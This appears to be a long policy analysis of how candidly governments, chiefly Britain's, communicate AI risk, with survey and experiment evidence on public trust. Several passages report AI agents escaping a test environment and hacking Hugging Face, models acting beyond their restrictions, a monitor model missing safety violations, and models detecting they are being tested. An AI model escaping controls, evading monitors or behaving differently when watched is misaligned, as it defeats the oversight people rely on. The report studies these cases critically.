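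A ministry might therefore favour candour if it counted uptake a year after a campaign rather than at the end, but only if bad news had arrived by then. If the product turned out well, the less candid campaign could look better on both dates.

Uptake should sometimes come first. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* accepts that authorities may be justified in persuading people, for example to wear seat belts, when they have good grounds for thinking they know the problem and what is best for people. But when important facts are uncertain or disputed, it argues, a lack of openness can hold back research and keep harmful practices going. A pandemic vaccine may protect others as well as the recipient, whereas a firm that turns down an AI tool mostly forgoes a benefit to itself, so the case for putting persuasion ahead of candour is weaker for AI tools.

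### Experiments on warnings about AI

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

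Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected people's ratings of AI's *immediate* harms. If the critics were right, these effects should be negative.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
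|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause the harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if it happened, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, but after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the +0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance. The one negative estimate, for impact in the second study, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Whichever headlines they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

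This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction make ordinary people forget AI's present harms. It does not rule out distraction inside institutions, because a regulator with a small staff can't investigate everything, even if members of the public can easily worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

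Other studies have looked at which warnings have the most effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and warnings about existential risk had the least. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with catastrophic risks.

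This advice may help campaigners, but it is a poor guide for a government that wants to be candid. A ministry that chose its warnings by how strongly people reacted would talk mainly about jobs and children, regardless of the evidence on other risks. That would be the same mistake as choosing reassurances by how much they raise uptake.

People's estimates of AI's most serious risks can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, would pose an existential risk rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards. People who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. The audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group, so the size of the change may not apply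 to the wider public. The survey also can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

Positive messages about AI can also increase support for it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology, but less supportive of regulation. A government that used such messages to build confidence might therefore weaken public demand for rules that would justify that confidence.

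General assurances from a government may achieve much less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government AI projects. People's existing views about privacy, government and AI mattered more.

None of these experiments compared a candid government warning about AI with a reassuring message and then measured trust in the government. Zhang (2026) came closer with an experiment in China. In April 2026, 635 adults read descriptions of AI risks that varied in how visible the risk was and who described it. The sources included governments, scientists and AI companies. Zhang measured trust in AI and in science, and how credible people found the information. The dataset, *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, came out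 in June without an analysis of the results.

### How far the results carry over to AI

Van der Bles and colleagues advise using a range, but this requires that someone can calculate one. A hospital can publish a range for the share of tumours its AI software misses, but nobody has a comparable figure for how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. When AISI told Burnham that the future of AI-built AI was "highly uncertain", it used the kind of wording that lowered trust more than a range did in the experiments. It may have had little choice, because an invented range would have implied knowledge that nobody has.

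Drawing on earlier reviews, Stedtnitz and colleagues report that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and often don't react badly at all when it comes from limited data. The experiments on statistics and COVID-19 vaccines mostly dealt with limited data, but experts on AI disagree about whether the gravest risks are real. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Candour about AI could therefore reduce trust more than candour about unemployment figures. But a government can't avoid this loss of trust by pretending that experts agree, because they argue in public.

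*The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports that people told that the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people told the evidence was high quality. A government that honestly described the evidence on many AI risks as weak should expect people to discount its warnings somewhat, which would be justified.

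Admitting a risk may damage trust less when people already expect harm. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI will do to jobs. Pessimistic people learn nothing new when a minister says that AI may destroy some jobs, and a denial would contradict what they already believe.

Warnings about vaccines and advanced AI also differ in what people can do with them. Someone who learns about a vaccine's side effects can refuse it or talk to a doctor, but someone who learns that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe can't protect themselves by giving up a chatbot. They can respond mainly as a citizen, for instance by supporting stricter rules. If warnings about catastrophe made people stop using reliable scan-reading software, they would lose its benefits without becoming any safer.

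The experiment on nuclear power may be a better guide to risks of this kind than the vaccine experiments, because a country decides together whether to build a power station. In that experiment, candour was associated with higher trust and lower support for the project. A government that was candid about catastrophic risks from AI might also gain trust but lose support for its plans to build data centres or speed up adoption.

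The vaccine experiments are more relevant to ordinary AI products that people can choose not to use. A patient who knows how often the hospital's software misses a tumour can ask a doctor to check the scan, and a worker who knows that a chatbot invents facts can check its answers. Both might use the product less, but they would be better at spotting its mistakes.

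## Is the public's distrust of AI misplaced, and does it hold back use?

Surveys of trust in AI can't show whether the public's distrust is misplaced, because they record people's opinions of AI and rarely compare them with how well it works. They do show that distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026, found that half of Britons use AI every week, although they worry about it, especially about privacy and trust. Distrust may matter more in public services, where individuals can't decide whether to use AI.

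### What the surveys ask about

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share who "aren't fans" at three in five. Those answers mostly measure liking, and someone could dislike a company and still think it good at controlling its models and preventing misuse. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (25 September 2026) measures trust more directly, because it covers the companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data.

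Other survey questions concern the government. A poll published in December 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, covered trust in institutions to act in the public's interest (findings reproduced on the blog Mr Branding, 2025). In Lee and See's terms, this is trust in purpose, but a well-meaning ministry can still buy a bad system. *UK AI Compass* reports on trust in the government to manage AI, which is closer to trust in its competence.

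Public bodies also use AI themselves. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked whether people trusted the public sector to use it responsibly (described in Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment (OECD, 2026, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*).

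Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked whether people trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them. Two international surveys covered AI more generally. The University of Melbourne describes one in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The more recent one is the *AI Monitor* from the polling firm Ipsos (2026).

| Source | People asked | Whom or what they might trust, and to do what | Result |
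|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, in Mr Branding | 1,928 UK adults, published December 2025 | Institutions, to act in the public's interest | 59% do not trust the government; 51% do not trust large technology companies |
| *UK AI Compass* | 2,911 UK adults, December 2025 | The government, to manage AI | 80% do not |
| Nesta, in Horton | Over 2,000 UK adults, published December 2025 | The public sector, to use AI responsibly | 40% do |
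| OECD | Adults across the OECD, 2025 | Government agencies, to achieve six outcomes with AI | 35% are confident of none, 22% of five or six |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Chatbots, to give accurate information | 63–70% do at least somewhat, on subjects such as health and the law |
| University of Melbourne | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI | 46% are willing to |
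| Ipsos | 32 countries, published June 2026 | AI tools, always | Among members of the Pacific trade forum APEC, from 52% (Australia) to 79% (China) do not, but use them anyway |

In one poll, 59 per cent of people distrusted the British government, and in another, 80 per cent did. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in the short time between them. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, because a person can believe that ministers mean well and still doubt that they can manage AI.

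The OECD's headline figure also needs careful reading. People rated their confidence in each outcome from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident. It calls people who were confident of no outcome "very skeptical", which includes anyone who gave every outcome a neutral 5. Up to a quarter of answers on each outcome were neutral or "do not know". In the United Kingdom, over 40 per cent of people had low confidence. People across the OECD evidently distinguish between what AI can do and what officials will do with it. They were more confident that AI would tailor services better (43 per cent) and cut costs (42 per cent) than that governments would use it fairly (35 per cent) or protect personal information (32 per cent).

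Enock and Margetts found much more trust, but they asked about a product that many of their respondents use. They also recruited people through a website for paid research participants. Of the sample, 59 per cent had a degree and 89 per cent rated their digital skills as good or very good, so respondents may be more at ease with chatbots than the general public.

People who agreed in the Ipsos survey that they "do not always trust AI tools, but use them anyway" may be well calibrated, because nobody should always trust a tool that sometimes makes mistakes.

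These surveys all predate Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026, so they can't show how people reacted to it. Worry was already growing in September, when YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of other warnings. Global attitudes have been steadier. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an edition of the *AI Monitor*, reports that they have shifted little since a sudden change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

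### Does distrust keep people from using AI?

The claim that distrust holds back AI use has some support in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a think-tank report subtitled "Building public trust to accelerate AI adoption". Ipsos polled 3,727 UK adults in May and June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*. Thirty-eight per cent cited a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it, making it the most commonly cited barrier.

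But 62 per cent did not cite it, and some people don't use AI because they see no point in it. In June 2026, 41 per cent of adults told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that they did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. More trust would not give these people, or the Canadian firms that see no benefit in AI, a reason to use it.

Many people who worry about AI also use it. In December 2025, 75 per cent of adults were concerned about people using AI irresponsibly and 69 per cent used AI tools, according to *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) by the research company Verian. These figures add up to 144 per cent, so at least 44 per cent of adults must have both had this concern and used AI. Verian draws its panel from a random sample of addresses, which makes its survey better evidence than a poll of volunteers. But Verian's *Artificial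 intelligence January 2026* (2026) gives a response rate of only 24 per cent, with 1,427 people completing the survey.

The same arithmetic applies to the University of Melbourne's survey, in which 66 per cent of people used AI regularly and 46 per cent were willing to trust it. At least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The researchers also compared results from 17 countries with those from their late 2022 survey, and found that people had become less trusting and more worried as use of AI grew. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the two surveys questioned different people, so they show national trends and not individuals changing their minds. Because use grew while trust fell, low trust was not a binding constraint in the ordinary sense, although Canada's government calls it one of "the binding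 constraints" on use. Use might have grown faster if trust had risen.

People who use AI more do trust it more. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* reports that 51 per cent of people who used AI more than six times a week somewhat trusted its output and 8 per cent completely trusted it. Among those who used it less than once a week, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute found that 26 per cent of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 per cent of non-users.

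These correlations could arise because trust leads people to use AI, as governments assume, or because using AI leads people to trust it. YouGov suggests in one article that trust may partly be "a function of familiarity", but concludes in another, about a December 2025 poll of 1,287 adults, that exposure to AI "has not built trust". In that poll, 34 per cent of respondents used AI frequently but only 18 per cent trusted it to make decisions.

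It is also possible that some people stop using a chatbot after catching it making things up. The remaining users would then trust it more than everyone else does, even though nobody's trust had risen. In that case the product's performance would be driving both trust and use, and an advertising campaign could not reproduce the effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon's finding on GM food, that trust in regulators reflects how acceptable people find the product, is another reason not to assume that trust comes first.

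An experiment that raised some people's trust in AI without changing the product could show whether distrust holds back use, but the Belgian experiment on government AI projects barely changed people's trust.

Distrust probably affects how much people use AI, and for what. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults, found that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use, largely because of worries about privacy and security. In YouGov's December poll, only 8 per cent said they would trust AI with every task. People with calibrated trust would also limit their use, though a government that wants the highest possible use will see this as a problem. The surveys don't show whether people are avoiding the right tasks.

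Some use of AI is hardly a choice. Seventy per cent of people in the King's College London survey found AI hard or impossible to avoid. *AI and the future of work*, another King's College London survey, found that the public was more negative than positive about AI in April 2026, yet more people expected to use it than did not. Some may want to use it, while others expect their employers to require it.

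### Private use and consent to public use

A person can use AI every day and oppose its use in the benefits office without contradicting themselves, because they can ignore a chatbot's recipe but not a decision about their benefit claim.

In Nesta's survey, 41 per cent of people thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. According to TechRound's breakdown of the results by service, support was highest for the National Health Service, at 38 per cent, and lowest for policing and defence, at 28 per cent. When Nesta asked what mattered most before the state introduced AI, 46 per cent chose public backing and 18 per cent chose saving money.

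The claim that distrust blocks adoption is more plausible for public projects, because organised opposition can stop them. The OECD reports that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, partly because people remembered earlier failures. But this distrust may not show up in usage figures. A hospital can start using scan-reading software without asking whether its patients trust it, so a rise in AI-assisted scan readings isn't evidence that patients have agreed to it.

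Campaigners for regulation also rely on the link between trust and adoption. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that people are less likely to adopt new technologies when they don't trust government policy to protect them. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89 per cent of people in the institute's poll supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Imogen Parker, also of the institute, argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) for AI that is "safe before sale", partly to build confidence and enable deployment. If distrust does little to reduce private use, this argument is somewhat weaker, as is the government's. But the public would still want a regulator, and a regulator might still prevent harm.

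A government also cannot count on general goodwill carrying over to its use of AI. The OECD found that individuals who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that countries with higher trust were not always more optimistic. Norwegians have long been among the most trusting people in the world, yet over 40 per cent of people in Norway expressed low confidence, as did over 40 per cent in the United Kingdom.

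### Why a low score can't show that the public is wrong

The invented example below compares people's estimates of how many errors AI makes per 100 answers in three uses with test results for each use.

| Use | Errors people expect | Errors in tests | How far off people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 10 | 2 | 8 too distrustful |
| Use B | 10 | 15 | 5 too trusting |
| Use C | 12 | 40 | 28 too trusting |
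| Average | 10.7 | 19 | 8.3 too trusting |

On average, people are about 8 points too trusting, but they are too distrustful of the first use. They barely distinguish between the three uses, since their estimates differ by only 2 points while the tested rates differ by 38. Their estimates are off by an average of 13.7 points, counting errors in either direction.

Suppose a campaign persuades people to expect 5 fewer errors from every use. Their estimate for the first use improves from 8 points off to 3, but the other two get worse, and the average mistake rises to 15.3 points. A warning that instead added 8.3 errors to each estimate would make the average estimate exactly right, but would reduce the average mistake only to 13.1 points. Publishing the three tested rates would correct every estimate if people believed them.

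Whether people are too trusting or too distrustful overall depends on how often they use each system. If 90 of every 100 answers came from the first system and 5 from each of the others, people would expect about 10 errors in those 100 answers and get between 4 and 5. They would then be too distrustful overall, even with the same beliefs about the same systems.

A pollster who asked these people "Do you trust AI?" would learn none of this. Their answers would also depend on how much reliability each person demands. Ten errors in 100 might be tolerable in film recommendations but would be alarming in drug doses. Two people who agree about how often a system fails can give opposite answers because its errors would harm one of them more.

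Many people also want things from AI that error rates don't measure. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports a November 2024 survey in which people ranked being able to explain an AI system's decision above its accuracy. A very accurate system that can't explain why it turned down a loan application may deserve less of their trust than its test results suggest.

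Concern about AI is even harder to call mistaken than distrust of it. In a survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran between November 2025 and March 2026, 74 per cent of people were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, as it sometimes is. *Brits fear AI is slipping out of human control* (Koopman, 2026) reports a poll in which 85 per cent of UK voters were concerned about AI systems acting beyond the restrictions placed on them. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models had done so during testing. The tests used unusual conditions, often with safeguards deliberately relaxed, so they don't show how common this would be in ordinary use. Even so, concern was easier to defend than the lack of concern reported by 13 per cent of voters.

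### Comparing opinion with performance

For a few uses of AI, public opinion can be compared with evidence. In November 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether cancer specialists or a specialist AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer from a scan (*Which do you think is more likely to be better at accurately*, 2026). In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the scans without AI. False alarms were at most slightly more common. This is a good reason to trust AI-supported screening, but radiologists still read the scans in the AI group. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the software or the specialist is better alone, and neither answer to YouGov's question is clearly wrong.

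In October, YouGov asked people how much they would trust a specialised AI tool to give an accurate medical diagnosis (*How much, if at all, would you trust a specialised artificial intelligence*, 2026). Answers to this broader question are harder to check, because error rates vary by tool and disease, and the right answer depends on which ones people have in mind.

In 2025 journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. Comparing this result with Enock and Margetts's figures does not establish overtrust. Their respondents were thinking of subjects such as health and public services, and people who report trusting AI "at least somewhat" may still check the answer. Chatbots also change faster than researchers can survey opinion about them, and developers have since replaced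 the models the journalists tested. A fair comparison would need the same versions, the same kinds of question and people's own estimates of the error rate.

Facial recognition shows why a national average can be the wrong measure for judging whether distrust is misplaced. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 39 per cent of the general population were concerned about the police using it, compared with 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people. In December 2025 the Home Office released tests of software that British police used to search their database of photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly offered a match for 5.5 per cent of Black people, 4 per cent of Asian people and 0.04 per cent of white people who were not in the database. The groups that were more concerned were therefore also more likely to be wrongly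 matched at that setting. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that did not have this fault.

Experts' opinions are a weaker benchmark, but they are useful where nobody can run a test. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys in the United States, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts may know more, or they may be optimistic because they chose to work on AI and benefit from it. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts having little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively. It is hard to attribute this part of the public's distrust to ignorance when so many experts share it.

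There is no benchmark for judging the public's views on the gravest risks. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The median machine-learning researcher puts the chance of an outcome that bad at about 5 per cent, and someone who agrees could choose either answer. There is also no test for the correct level of trust in a government to manage AI.

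## How candid have governments been about AI risk in 2025 and 2026?

British ministers became much franker about AI risk during 2026, and by the end of November the Prime Minister was reading his advisers' doubts aloud to MPs. Ministers have been better at admitting that dangers exist than at saying how likely or how large those dangers are. The American government has been more secretive about how it tests AI models, although it has openly urged people to prepare for weaknesses in encryption.

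### A new name and an admission

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias.

The new name suggested ministers were worried mainly about criminals and hostile states. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that the risks might also come "from the models themselves", and that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks". A written statement on the UK Parliament website made the same admission. It praised American companies for taking security seriously, but promised that AISI would test models from any country.

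Kyle was candid about what the government did not know. He also assumed that Britain would "deploy AI across our economy" in the meantime. A month earlier, ministers had accepted a plan to speed up that deployment.

### The warning to businesses

On 15 April 2026 two ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that new AI models were becoming able to do "work that previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in a company's defences. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI had recently found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had tested before.

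This was a good warning because it was specific, drew on the government's own tests and went to people who could act on it. It was also easy to give because the letter did not conflict with the government's economic plans. A firm worried about hackers will improve its defences and can keep adopting AI. It would have taken more candour for ministers to tell the same firms that the AI products they were buying were unreliable.

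### MPs ask for answers

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. On 7 September Narayan told Parliament about this kind of incident.

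Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was having trouble even meeting AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, he complained that AISI had left a meeting request made in July unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote.

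AISI had little more than 100 technical staff and a great deal to test that summer, so its slow reply does not show that it was hiding anything. But MPs question experts on the public's behalf, and Byrne said the committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry. AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, and finally from AISI and senior officials.

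### From "doomerism" to honesty

Narayan assured Byrne on 23 September that the risks of advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny and informed public debate" (Narayan, 2026). A week later, he said there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026).

A middle position on AI risk is not necessarily calibrated. If one group thinks a disaster has a 1 per cent chance and another thinks it has a 50 per cent chance, the evidence may support either estimate or neither. A minister who aims for the midpoint bases his view on what the loudest people on each side say rather than on the evidence.

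In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan said "I also want to convey honesty". He explained that many of AI's problems cross borders, and that Britain cannot isolate itself from powerful models that developers distribute openly. His honesty was therefore about the limits of British power, which politicians don't often volunteer, rather than the size of the risk. He acknowledged that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and said the government took such warnings "extremely seriously". This did not reveal how likely he thought they were to come true, since people can take a warning seriously while thinking it very unlikely.

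He was less cautious about AI's abilities. He treated a disputed forecast as a fact when he said "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence."

His written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more informative. He wrote that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions", and that it was taking only "the first steps" towards a plan for responding to them. He also disclosed that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. By publishing these figures, Narayan acknowledged that government systems had security flaws, but he gave attackers very little help because he did not name the departments or describe the flaws. The figures do not show how serious the flaws were or how much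 government code remained unchecked.

Narayan also wrote that ministers had been working with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, which implies that Britain could lose this access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more direct in November, saying that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it will see new models early or hear about incidents. Companies could therefore keep dangers from the government, which would then be unable to tell the public about them.

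### The four guardrails

Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, on 30 November. He called for international agreement on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And the public should be able to have confidence in AI as a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors".

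The guardrail on openness makes developers responsible for telling governments and the public what they need to know. It does not oblige a government to pass on what a developer has told it.

Burnham explained the guardrail on confidence slightly differently in person. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham said the public needed confidence in AI and that "therefore" developers should concentrate on getting their models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones. In this version, developers have to earn public confidence through their behaviour. The Prime Minister's Office, in its version, made confidence part of the guardrail itself, so the guardrail is easier to read as a goal for public opinion.

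He told MPs that he did not want "to alarm anybody". In the same answer he said that AI would bring "huge societal gains" in the next decade, without the doubt he attached to the risks. The size of the gains is also unknown, so a fully calibrated statement would have been tentative about both.

### The AISI letter as risk communication

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave the warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. The government published the letter within minutes of announcing Burnham's evidence. It was much more open than it had been about BSE, when ministers knew officials were worried about human health and did not tell the public. Although the letter was bad news, it suited the Prime Minister because it supported the agreement he hoped to reach while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027.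 AISI's advice on a subject where candour would embarrass ministers would be a better test of openness.

The directors' claims differ in how precise they are and how easily anyone can check them.

The most precise statement concerns hacking. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Starting from one-hour tasks, doubling every eight months would bring AI to tasks of nearly three hours after a year, and doubling every five months would bring it to more than five hours. Anyone can check next year whether the trend has continued, and AISI will look wrong if it has not.

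The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is weaker, because it comes from the AI companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's figure measures how much it used its agents, not what they achieved, and Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading a project.

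De Zoete and Burnikell were the bluntest about safety. They wrote that there are "no known methods" of guaranteeing that a model will always do what its developers want. This is true, but no method guarantees that of a human employee either, and readers also need to know how often models misbehave and how much harm results. They also wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Officials used similar wording about BSE to suggest that beef was safe, while De Zoete and Burnikell used it to suggest danger. In both cases, a lack of evidence for one claim does not prove the opposite, but their use is fairer because people who want to build a powerful machine should have to show that it is safe.

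AISI's tests supply some of the missing numbers. Faisal reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed them in 19 per cent of cases. When it could also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, it missed them in 51 per cent. This matters to any company planning to use one model to supervise another. In 85 per cent of runs, the model also suspected it was being tested, so good behaviour in such tests is less reassuring than it looks.

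The letter's conclusion is vaguer than any of this. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with "potentially" significant consequences. Each hedge is defensible, but with all of them together, the sentence would be true whether the chance was 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

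The directors could have given a judgement even though they could not have calculated a range. British intelligence analysts face the same problem when they assess whether a country will go to war, and they use a published scale that matches words to probabilities. On that scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, and "a realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 per cent. The passages Burnham read out contain no such estimate and no date. A reader can't tell whether AISI thinks people might lose control of AI in two years or in twenty, or whether "harm" means more fraud or the end of civilisation.

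The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a longer explanation for the public, *Technical primer*, the same day. It set out what developers could do and what evidence would help people keep track of the problem. It also noted that there were reasons progress "could slow down as well as speed up", a point missing from the passages Burnham read.

The Prime Minister's Office gave most of the account of what the government was doing. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, AISI would publish details of international standards within weeks, and the Budget had put another £500 million into testing models and defending public services. There would be a national cyber plan on 9 December and a review of every department's defences. Most of these measures deal with cyber-attacks. On the danger that people might lose control of AI, Burnham offered standards, diplomacy and a request that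 companies be "transparent and responsible". He announced no power to stop a dangerous model, a gap the business committee had pointed out less than two weeks earlier.

### How the doubt wore off

AISI's uncertainty grew fainter as other people repeated its message.

| Who | Wording | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| De Zoete and Burnikell | AI "could advance faster" than control; "highly uncertain" | A possibility, with strong doubt |
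| Prime Minister's Office, in its summary | "it looks like we could be approaching a moment" when AI development needs few or no humans | A possibility |
| Burnham, in the same announcement | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | A fact |

These statements differ slightly in subject, but most readers would take them as one warning. The Prime Minister's Office also said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", though some people had expected this pace. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years.

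The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributed to AISI's letter the claim that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting. The remark may be right, but the newspaper's readers would have trusted it as the judgement of a technical institute.

Burnham also gave no count for his most striking statistic, that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. November's total was therefore more than six times the recent monthly average, but that could mean 7 reports after 6 in the previous six months, or 700 after 600. Publishing the count would have made this clear without helping an attacker. Organisations may also have become more likely to report an attack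 as AI-assisted after weeks of news coverage.

By 2 December Narayan had moved some way from his complaint about doomerism. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reports that Narayan suggested he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction. The two remarks are compatible, since someone can worry about a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still find other people too gloomy, but a listener who noticed the change would want to know what caused it. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since he took office in July. His remark is about how much people were discussing the risk, which can rise without any change in the risk itself.

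### Do the warnings exaggerate?

Some critics think ministers are repeating a story the AI industry tells about itself. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he adds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

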